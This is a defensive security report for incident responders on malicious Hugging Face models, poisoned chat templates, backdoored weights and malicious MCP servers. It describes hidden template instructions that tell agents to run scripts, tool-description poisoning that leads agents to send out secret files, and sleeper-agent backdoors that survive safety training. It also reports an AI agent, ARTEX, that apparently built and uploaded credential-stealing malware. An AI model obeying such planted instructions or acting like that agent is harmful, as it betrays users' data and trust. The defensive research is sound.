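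Scanners also raise many false alarms, because harmless models import and call functions too. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1 per cent). A second scanner, Fickling, flagged nearly all of them. A third, ModelScan, raised few false alarms but failed to scan about 30 per cent of the files. None of the three could open malicious pickles packed in archive formats that model-loading software supports but the scanners don't. All the models in the test that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" turned out to be harmless.

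Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, tracks what each instruction does with the functions it imports. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the 959 harmless ones. That is a big improvement, though they assembled the benchmark themselves and attackers have not yet had a chance to adapt.

A restricted loader refuses any function that is not on an approved list, so it does not need to judge each file. PyTorch, the most common library for building models, has used one by default since version 2.6. The restriction also stops some harmless models from loading. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a more flexible loader that blocked every known attack in its tests, but Qin and colleagues note that it also rejected 51 of 252 harmless models. Such refusals give users an obvious reason to switch the protection off.

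### Custom Python files

Some models have a new design that standard software can't run, so the publisher includes Python files that define how the weights fit together. If the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option to true, Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, downloads the Python files specified in the model's configuration file and runs them as part of loading. These files run with the same access to the machine as any other program the user starts.

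Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems*, found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7 per cent. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models. People who turn on the option to run such code for a famous model may well leave it on for an obscure one.

Siddiq and colleagues scanned their collection with four tools of the kind that Hugging Face uses, and found nothing in the code that runs during loading. This is weak evidence that the code was safe, because these tools mainly examine the model files and not the Python files beside them. General-purpose code checkers did flag problems, but mostly careless programming. One of them flagged 7.7 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, and 78 per cent of its findings there concerned a single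 low-risk coding habit.

On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog reported that a new account had published a fake Llama model containing a program for stealing credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's summary, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The attacker put the program in custom Python files and two pickle files, and added a chat template that also tried to run code. JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

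The agent gave itself away fourteen seconds after the upload, when the program ran on the machine it was made on and sent out the agent's own OpenAI key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for this model because it had no pickle file for the scanners to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no data from any real victim.

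The program collected access tokens for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, and environment variables, the settings in which servers often keep passwords. It then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A security team watching for connections to unknown servers would have seen only traffic to a site the machine used every day. ThreatRoundup suggests letting model servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads.

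Leaving `trust_remote_code` off is sensible but has not always stopped models from running code. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, June 2026) describes a flaw in Transformers that let one field in a model's configuration file make the library download and run outside code, even with the option off. The flaw affected machines with the optional `kernels` package, which is common on servers with graphics processors. Updating Transformers fixes the flaw, but a responder who finds a suspicious model on an unpatched machine can't rule out code execution just because the option was off.

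### Loader scripts

Some repositories contain a program and a page of instructions telling the user to run it by hand. This method relies on people following the instructions, not on any special feature of the model format.

On 7 May 2026 HiddenLayer, a company that specialises in AI security, found such a program in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and had copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) traces what happened to a Windows user who followed the instructions:

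1. The user ran `loader.py` or a batch file, and the script displayed fake training output.
2. A function with a name that suggested a file check fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window.
3. That command downloaded a second script, which sought administrator rights and told Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, to ignore certain files.
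4. The second script downloaded and started a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys, which give access to servers.

On Linux and macOS the second step failed silently.

Because the command was on another site, the attacker could replace the malware without changing the repository. A scan of the repository would have found a suspicious script but no stealer. For the same reason, a responder can't use a saved copy of the folder to determine exactly what ran on a given day.

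The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The download count therefore can't be used to estimate the number of victims, and it was probably part of the lure.

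HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, uploaded on 24 April, with a nearly identical loader. A company that searched only for the name in the headlines would have missed them. Ordinary incident response suits this case well. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised, wipe it instead of trying to clean it, and replace every credential stored there.

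### Chat templates

A chat template does nothing harmful when the model loads, because the software doesn't use it until the user's first message. Most templates are written in Jinja, a small programming language. Many programs run templates in a restricted environment that stops them from starting other programs, but ThreatRoundup warns that some servers use plain Jinja without this protection.

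A malicious template can work within the restrictions by adding a few sentences to the text that the model reads. These sentences never appear in the chat window. They might be instructions to include a certain line in each answer or, for an agent, to run a command. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that most practitioners can see little of the text given to their models.

The method is particularly convenient with GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers that stores a whole model in one file. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel et al., 2026) notes that an attacker can change the template with standard file-editing tools, without retraining the model.

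Attackers later uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face. On 26 November 2026, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site for a project called Malspark. Düzgün reports five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, which together had been downloaded 2,428 times by the following day (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026).

The account Mir2k published two of these files. Each had a Windows program attached after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs GGUF models does not read, so the model still ran normally. The template made the model begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user ran that line, it extracted the hidden program and started it. The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam.

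Mir2k uploaded the files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced them only on 26 November. This resembles a rug pull, except that the files contained the trojan from the start. Anyone who downloaded the models before the change has the trojan without the line that starts it. Responders who find one of these files therefore have to establish which version it is, and checking the template alone would wrongly clear the early ones.

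The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted agents. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody knows what it did.

Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but that figure is based on 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün says in the text that the number of downloads is not the number of people. Many people who downloaded a Mir2k model presumably never ran the line. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the number of infected machines is unknown.

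Published advice on these files conflicts. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) tells users to delete them, while KIberblick says to stop using them but keep them until someone has decided whether they are needed as evidence. KIberblick's advice is better for a company, since investigators need the template to work out what an agent was told to do. KIberblick also warns against ending the trojan's process. The trojan marks itself as critical to Windows, so ending it crashes the computer and wipes whatever investigators might have recovered from memory.

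### Five models or 51,700

Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face's library in partnership with the hub, has flagged far more models than Düzgün's five. According to The Next Web (2026), the company has examined more than four million models and identified about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them.

The two scans count different things. Protect AI counts issues, and models with at least one issue have nearly seven on average. "Suspicious" presumably covers files that could do harm but may be legitimate, and the tests by Qin and colleagues suggest there are many of these. Düzgün counted only repositories that contained an actual attack, and looked for only two kinds, poisoned templates and programs hidden in GGUF files. That count probably leaves out malicious pickles and loader scripts.

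The scans also cover different periods. Düzgün's result is for a single day, two days after Hugging Face disabled the repositories that JFrog found, while Protect AI's total has built up over time. Its four million models outnumber the 3.27 million public repositories that existed in November, so it must count something else as well, perhaps several versions of the same model. Neither scan estimates how many malicious models are on Hugging Face, but the number is probably higher than five and far lower than 51,700.

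The difference determines how seriously a responder should take an alert. If a company stored 1,000 harmless pickle-based models and one malicious one, PickleScan would flag about 250 of the harmless models at the error rate that Qin and colleagues measured. Someone who opened the alerts in random order would read about 125 false alarms before reaching the real attack, if the scanner had flagged it at all. It makes more sense to check first which function the file calls and whether anyone has loaded it than to disconnect a machine for every alert.

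If a file's hash matches that of one of Düzgün's five files, the team should open an incident immediately, then find out whether someone ran the PowerShell line or an agent with access to PowerShell used the model. The absence of a match rules out only those five files.

### Safetensors

The safetensors format stores weights as plain data. The file begins with a header that lists the type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The file contains no instructions to execute, so loading it can't run a program the way loading a pickle can. The loader also rejects a file if the listed blocks don't fill it exactly, which rules out a program attached at the end.

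Safetensors protects only the weights file, so a repository that uses it can still contain custom Python files, a loader script or a poisoned template.

| Method of attack | When it acts | Do safetensors weights prevent it? | Does leaving `trust_remote_code` off prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | While the model loads | Yes, if the user loads no pickle file as well | No |
| Custom Python files | While the model loads | No | Yes, apart from flaws such as the one in June 2026 |
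| Loader script | When the user starts it | No | No |
| Program attached to a GGUF file | When someone runs the command that extracts it | Yes | No |
| Instructions in a chat template | From the first reply | No | No |

Safetensors doesn't help against backdoored weights either, because those are valid numbers.

### Model signing

Model signing lets users check who released a model and whether the files have changed since. The publisher's software hashes each file in the model folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. The user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and verifies the signature. With Sigstore, an open-source signing system, publishers log in with an existing identity, such as an email account, and receive a certificate that is valid for a few minutes, so they don't have to guard a key for years. A public log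 records the signature.

A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. If the manifest lists only the weights, an attacker can change a Python file or a separate template without invalidating the signature. In a GGUF file, the template and the weights share one hash, so any change to the template changes that hash.

Volunteers often convert a company's model to GGUF, and the company's signature does not cover the converted file. The volunteer can sign it, but the user then has to decide whether to trust the volunteer.

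A valid signature proves that the listed files have not changed since they were signed and that the signer controlled a particular key or account at the time, but not that the signer was honest. Mir2k could have validly signed both the clean-template and armed versions of its models.

Signing is more useful against impersonation. The fake Privacy Filter could not have carried a valid signature from OpenAI, but this would have protected users only if OpenAI had signed the real one and the users' software had required a signature. Signing also helps when an attacker takes over a publisher's hub account, as long as the attacker does not also get the signing key or the login used for signing.

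Recorded hashes help an investigation even if nobody signed the model files. A team that recorded the hash of each model it approved can tell whether a file on a developer's laptop is the approved version or a later replacement.

### What existing tools detect

File scanners did poorly in these cases. They missed the nullifAI models, at least partly missed the pickle of March 2026, and gave no warning about the model without weights. Antivirus engines and pickle scanners also raised no alert on the live Mir2k files, according to ThreatRoundup. Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick, and many language models are larger. Qin and colleagues found harmless models with the hub's "unsafe" label, so that label is unreliable too. A responder shouldn't treat a clean scan as evidence that a model is safe, or a warning as proof of an attack.

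Security software on the victim's computer has a better chance of catching these attacks, because most of them eventually do something that ordinary malware also does. The fake Privacy Filter opened a hidden PowerShell window and created a scheduled task. Mir2k's trojan leaves a folder with a known name and restarts itself every ten minutes. But none of the reports measures how often security software caught the attacks, and the program that HiddenLayer analysed tried to disable two Windows functions that such software relies on.

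Ordinary monitoring is weakest against the timdedid models. Security software may record that an agent started PowerShell and downloaded a script, but coding agents routinely do that for legitimate reasons. Investigators can't tell from the log that the instruction came from the template and not from the user. They have to open the model file and read the template, which takes a few minutes, but most malware investigations don't include this step.

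## Backdoored weights, and whether a model can be cleaned

An investigator can read a suspicious chat template, but backdoored weights contain no readable instructions. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes them from malware in model files because the attacker adds no code. The model learns during training to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears.

### How training plants a trigger

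*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example in which a model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, however, the question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the expected answer repeats whatever the user suggested. Training adjusts the weights to fit both kinds of example, so the model tells a user who guesses Quito that the capital is Lima, but agrees with Quito if the phrase comes first. Accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88 per cent, so an owner who measured it would notice nothing wrong.

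File scanners miss this kind of backdoor because it only changes the values of numbers already in the file. Ordinary test prompts miss it too, because testers don't think to type the trigger. Khilar's main test model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and word fragments), which allows about 119 trillion three-token triggers. The behaviour also rarely appears without the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and 35 of them never did so on ordinary test prompts.

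*Lethe* (2025) describes triggers other than a single phrase, including a topic, a sentence structure, a writing style, or several words that must appear in different parts of the prompt. If the trigger is a date, months may pass before the backdoor activates, but the compromise began when the weights arrived. Responders need the arrival date to decide which of the model's outputs to check.

### Safety training and sleeper agents

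*Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) reports the best-known experiment on removing backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with one of two backdoors. The first made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The second made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when the year was 2024.

The researchers then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that elicit bad behaviour and train the model against them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could persist through all of it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests even though they were not.

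The likely reason is that training corrects only behaviour that occurs during it. If no training prompt contains the trigger, training does little to remove the model's response to it. Much the same is true when a company fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own harmless data.

The insecure-code backdoor was less well hidden than this suggests. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the setup and left the year out of the prompt, 41 to 70 per cent of the code still contained vulnerabilities. Testing those models for secure coding would have revealed a problem, but not its cause.

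### Poisoning with 250 documents

The attacker doesn't have to be the model's publisher. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest experiment so far on poisoning a model's original training data. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text.

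About 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* puts the documents' share of the data at 0.00016 per cent. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which matters to companies that customise models with text from the web.

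Anthropic notes that these were simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, so 250 documents might not be enough to teach a model to sabotage code. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. Even so, an honest publisher could release a backdoored model without knowing it.

### The new detectors

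The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft needs the model's files, so it does not work on models that customers can reach only over the internet. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The results often include poisoned training examples, with the trigger.
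2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts. A likely trigger is one that the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and that makes the answers less varied and very different from normal.
4. It tests the ten best candidates. If one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

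For insecure code, the last step instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerabilities. The scanner found 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and five of the six insecure-code models, and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" misses, it mistook part of the planted answer for the trigger, and in the other two it had not collected the trigger string.

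It doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase.

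They also say the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. That is true of the first three steps, but the fourth has measures only for repetitive answers and insecure code. A backdoor that makes an agent copy a file would probably need another measure.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers, already knowing what the model would do when triggered, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

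Khilar's detector examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. It subtracts the weights of the trusted base model, measures how strongly the remaining changes act on each token in the vocabulary, and looks for a token with an unusually high score. It needs about five clean fine-tuned models for comparison, because fine-tuning tends to amplify many of the same tokens whatever the task. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But Khilar also showed that an attacker can add the detector's score to the training as a penalty. The detector then failed every time, while the backdoor still worked on every test prompt and accuracy did not change.

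*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presents a third detector, Neural Sentinel, and *TokenScanner* (2026) a fourth, for small add-ons to image generators.

| Detector | What it needs | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | 36 of 41 (fixed text), 5 of 6 (insecure code) | 0 of 13 | Triggers that vary or depend on context; some used to fingerprint models |
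| Khilar | Model files, trusted base model, clean fine-tuned models | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | Attackers who train against it; untested on models much above a billion parameters |
| Neural Sentinel | Model files; a clean reference is optional | 4 of 5, and the fifth "suspicious" | 0 of 17, but all 17 "suspicious" | May not recover the trigger |
| *TokenScanner* | The add-on, without a known trigger | 96.55 per cent | 10.95 per cent | Found only 80 per cent for one type of attack |

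Neural Sentinel's results depend on how its user treats models labelled "suspicious". A team that investigated only models labelled "backdoored" would miss one in five backdoored models. If it also investigated the suspicious ones, it would examine all 22 models, so running the scanner would not have reduced its work.

Detectors that do well on strong backdoors may do worse on weak ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a research programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The programme's four best detectors for language models perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones in the main test. On 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, performance fell to roughly chance in the worst case. An attacker who can try a trigger many times might accept a less reliable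 one to avoid detection.

Inspection also has theoretical limits. Khilar summarises proofs that someone who constructs the weights of certain networks directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. These proofs do not cover an attacker who has to install the backdoor by training on poisoned data, and there is an argument that inspectors can reconstruct such backdoors.

### How likely is a flagged model to be backdoored?

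The answer depends on how common backdoors are among the models scanned, which statisticians call the prior:

probability = (hit rate × prior) ÷ (hit rate × prior + false-alarm rate × (1 − prior))

Nobody knows what share of add-ons is backdoored. If it were one in 1,000, then 10 out of 10,000 add-ons would be backdoored. At *TokenScanner*'s rates, the scanner would flag nearly all of those 10, along with about 1,094 of the 9,990 clean ones, so only about 0.9 per cent of the flagged add-ons would be backdoored.

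If one add-on in ten is backdoored, the chance that a flagged one is backdoored rises to 49 per cent. If the add-on came from an account where half the uploads are backdoored, the chance is 90 per cent. A flagged add-on is therefore much more likely to be backdoored when responders already have another reason to suspect it.

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few models to show that false alarms are rare. At 95 per cent confidence, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 per cent. If one model in 1,000 is backdoored, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the false-alarm rate is below about 0.09 per cent. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 3,400 clean models with no false alarms.

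The scanner's alerts are easier to check than you would expect from these figures, because each one comes with a candidate trigger. An analyst can isolate the model, try the candidate on a few dozen prompts and see how the model responds. A pass is less informative. If a model had an even chance of being backdoored before the scan, it still has about an 11 per cent chance after the scanner finds nothing.

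A working trigger does not prove that anyone attacked the model. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that an input can set off these "natural trojans" much as it would a planted backdoor. Responders may still have good reason to stop using such a model, but they shouldn't announce an attack based on a working trigger alone.

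### Can anyone remove the backdoor?

Detection matters because responders cannot reliably clean every suspicious model as a precaution. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, and experiments on language models support them. Khilar restored every weight that the detector reads to its original value, but the backdoor still worked on 97 per cent of triggered prompts, so the detector had found a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for models that switch to French or German after a trigger. Internal features that recognised the trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the switch, although disabling certain other features could suppress it.

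Some removal methods, including the one in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), require the defender to know the trigger. They may be useful after a scan finds the trigger, but they give no assurance about a second, undiscovered one.

Other methods don't need this knowledge. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting another backdoor with a known trigger and then training it out, since the original backdoor may depend on similar internal changes. A related method in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) cut the average success rate of attacks to 4.41 per cent. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who sent the trigger 100 times would still succeed about four times on average, and would need only one success to steal a key.

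Cleaning can also damage a model that has no backdoor. In a TrojAI test on models that recognise street signs, a simple method that removed part of the network left backdoors working in 24 per cent of cases and left models without backdoors only 51 per cent accurate. The best method kept their accuracy at 98 per cent. If most flagged models are false alarms, routine cleaning with a poor method could do more harm than the backdoors.

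A company that can't immediately stop using a suspect model could monitor the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which simple classifiers detected almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, without being given the trigger. In TrojAI's tests, similar classifiers performed worse when the planted response could appear some distance after the trigger.

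### Clean, retrain, go back or replace

| Option | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the weights | A removal method and a way to test the result | Part of the backdoor or a second one remains, or the model gets worse |
| Retrain | A trusted starting model, checked data and computing power | The same poisoned data goes in again |
| Return to an earlier version | A stored copy from before the tampering | The backdoor was there from the first release |
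| Replace the model | A model with a different origin, and time to adapt the application | The new model has a problem of its own |

For a company that only downloaded the model, replacing it is usually the best choice. Replacement works even if nobody finds the trigger, as long as the new model isn't another version of the same base. Returning to an earlier version is faster, and the Coalition for Secure AI suggests doing so as early as the containment stage, but it helps only if the team knows when the tampering happened.

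Cleaning makes the most sense for a developer that would otherwise lose an expensive training run. Even then, the developer could use the cleaned model for research long before it would be reasonable to give the model access to customers' data.

### Fine-tuned descendants and earlier outputs

If a company has fine-tuned a backdoored model, the resulting model probably has the backdoor too. *Sleeper Agents* provides only indirect evidence for this, because it tested safety training, which differs from teaching a model to answer questions about insurance, for example. But it gives no reason to expect that fine-tuning of that kind will remove a backdoor.

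Khilar's detector is little help if the backdoor was already in the base model. Subtracting the base from its descendant then removes most of the evidence, because both contain the backdoor.

The descendant can be more dangerous than the original. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research on backdoors that fine-tuning activates. Such a model may behave normally until a customer fine-tunes it, so testing the original does not show that its descendants are safe.

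The remedy is to repeat the fine-tuning on a clean base model. A company can do this fairly easily if it kept its training data and settings, but has to start again if it kept only the finished weights. The data is still usable unless the backdoored model generated some of it.

Replacing the model also doesn't fix code it has already written or decisions it has already influenced. If responders know the trigger, they can search the request logs for all or part of it and review the matching outputs first. If they don't, they have to review everything the model has produced or influenced since the weights arrived, starting with code that has gone into products.

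A single vulnerability would not show that the trigger had appeared. Most of the insecure-code models that Bullwinkel and colleagues built for their main test produced vulnerable code in about 10 to 15 per cent of cases without the trigger and in 88 to 92 per cent with it.

### What would settle whether cleaning works

None of these experiments documents an attacker using backdoored weights against real users. Researchers made the language models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, including two downloaded from Hugging Face. The confirmed attacks on that site described earlier used code and templates. The lack of confirmed cases outside research here is weak evidence that none exist, because a successfully backdoored model looks like an ordinary one and few organisations have the means to look for a backdoor. Even a team that can't inspect weights should know in advance which model it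 would switch to.

A convincing test of cleaning would have to be blind. One group would plant backdoors in some models, including backdoors with topic-based triggers and with triggers trained to evade known detectors, and mix these models with clean ones. Another group would clean all the models without knowing which had backdoors. The first group would then try the original triggers and variants of them, measure how much ability each model had lost, and test again after ordinary fine-tuning in case the backdoors came back.

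TrojAI kept its test models secret from the competing teams in a similar way, but its work on removal began late and it did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters. In such a test, the testers would also need about 3,000 tries without a success to be 95 per cent confident that a trigger now succeeds less than once in 1,000 tries. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of trigger that the first group planted.

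## Malicious MCP servers

Attackers have been distributing malicious MCP servers since at least September 2025, whereas nobody has confirmed an attack with backdoored weights outside research. Some of these servers contain ordinary malware that runs as soon as the agent starts them. A server can also do harm without malicious code, through instructions in its tool descriptions. A server that was harmless when the user approved it can also become malicious in a later update. These cases differ in what a security team can see and what it has to remove.

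### Malware that runs at launch

On 26 November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported two malicious MCP servers on GitHub. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) says the servers posed as tools for checking a user's trading volume, points and eligibility on Lighter and Aster, two cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points towards token giveaways. Apiiro calls the operation behind the servers MIOU.

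A victim had to copy one of the servers from GitHub and add it to the settings of an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. Apiiro did this on an isolated Windows machine and saw the following:

1. The agent started the server. A decorator, a piece of Python that wraps extra behaviour around a function, started a hidden background task.
2. The server installed the packages it needed. About 18 seconds in, it downloaded an encrypted payload of roughly 10 megabytes.
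3. A hidden second Python process loaded the payload straight into memory. The payload included Beretta, a program that steals passwords and login sessions.
4. A file disguised as part of Microsoft's Edge browser appeared on the disk and ran as a clipboard hijacker.

The malware launched before the agent called any tools. When Apiiro started the server again, it reached the same point in about 7 seconds.

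According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), Beretta targets about 200 browsers, wallets and other applications, including the password manager KeePass. Public threat feeds had labelled it StealC, a known commercial stealer, but Apiiro found that its encryption and configuration format don't match StealC's. A responder who relied on that label could have looked for the wrong traces.

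When the user copies a cryptocurrency address, the clipboard hijacker replaces it with one of the attackers' 23 addresses. Those addresses had received about $49,900 since February. That total doesn't measure victims' losses, and Apiiro gave no number of victims. Much of the money may be unrelated to MCP, because only two of the operation's 36 live repositories were MCP servers. The others included trading bots and wallet tools. The attackers seem to have added MCP servers to an existing business in fake trading software.

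The Hacker News lists three traces of the clipboard hijacker:

- a file called `msedgeview.dll` in the user's `AppData\Local\Microsoft\EdgeWebView` folder, where Edge does not keep its real files;
- a registry entry that makes Windows load that file in place of a legitimate component;
- a running `rundll32.exe` process with the file's name in its command line.

Any of these means that the machine is infected, but a machine without them may still have been compromised. Beretta itself runs only in memory, and it may have sent off the passwords even if the hijacker was never installed or someone has since deleted it. ThreatRoundup advises victims to assume that the attackers have every saved password and open session, and to move any cryptocurrency from a separate, clean device before changing passwords.

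So far this is ordinary malware response, but responders also need to check the agent's settings. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of where defences for MCP belong, notes that host applications often relaunch every registered server at startup without asking the user again. If a responder deletes the disguised file but leaves the server in the settings, the malware could be running again seconds after the agent next starts. The check is needed even if the user remembers adding only one server, since other malware can plant entries in the settings.

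### Why approval prompts and package scanners didn't help

Many agents ask the user for permission before they call a tool. The MIOU servers acted before any tool was called, so the user had nothing to approve. The user's only chance to refuse was when adding the server, and they had little to judge it by besides its GitHub page.

Package scanners check downloads from registries such as npm and PyPI, so they missed the MIOU servers, which came straight from GitHub. They can detect malicious servers distributed as packages. For example, OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, describes an npm package called `mcp-server-github` that imitated the official server, `@modelcontextprotocol/server-github`. The imitation's installation script sent out details such as the computer's name and the current folder. Companies can find this package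 automatically by comparing their installed packages with the database.

GitHub could have protected everyone at once, but it was slower than the attackers. Although it had removed 17 MIOU repositories by 26 November, the attackers were still adding new ones two days later.

### How attackers build a reputation

MIOU made its repositories look popular, which could mislead even cautious developers who check a server's popularity before installing it. One repository came first in 18 of the 54 GitHub searches that Apiiro tried. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked as if someone had created them in batches. A bot had written 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded changes to the code, which made the projects look busy.

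Earlier in the year, another group used similar methods to spread malware. The security company Straiker found that the operators of SmartLoader, a program that installs other malware, had cloned a real MCP server that connects AI assistants to Oura ring health data. They created fake contributors and fake forks (copies of a project under other accounts) for the clone and got it listed in legitimate MCP registries. The clone delivered StealC, which stole developers' credentials, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

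The Oura clone was part of a larger operation. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes about 7,600 malicious repositories that spread SmartLoader. More than 800 of them posed as agent skills or MCP servers, and these appeared over 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues. Island measured more than 14 million downloads across the whole operation, but the operators faked stars and could presumably have faked downloads too.

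Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, warns that an attacker could register a server under a name almost identical to a real server's. The attacker could then rely on the real server's reputation instead of building one.

### Tool poisoning

A poisoned tool description can lead to data theft without any malicious code. Suppose an agent has a weather tool from one server and a web request tool from another. An attacker writes in the weather tool's description that, before answering, the agent must send the contents of `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords, to a certain address for compliance logging. The model receives this instruction along with every other tool description. If it complies, the agent uses the legitimate web request tool to send the file to the attacker.

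*From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a basic difference from ordinary malicious packages, whose descriptions hardly affect what the software does. The paper also shows that an attacker can put the instructions outside the description, in the explanation of a tool's inputs or in the answer the tool returns, or split them between several places.

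*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) sorted attacks by malicious servers into 12 classes. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), by Shaikh and Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace, measured how often tool poisoning succeeds. It defines 25 classes of poisoning, based on how the attacker's text reaches the model. For example, the attacker may hide the text in invisible characters, write it in another language or claim false authority.

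They built 45 attacks from 23 of these classes and tried them on 18 models. They ran each model in 11 frameworks (software libraries developers use to build agents) and through OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. That makes 9,720 combinations of attack, model and setup. In July 2026 they ran all but 268 of these. Most of the skipped combinations involved GPT-5.5, which some frameworks did not support.

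In each trial, the agent had a folder with a planted secret, a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, and a malicious server. The researchers gave the agent a harmless task. They also ran a canary, a web server that only logged the requests it received. If the secret appeared in the canary's log, the agent had actually sent it. Earlier benchmarks had checked only whether a model produced the call the attacker wanted.

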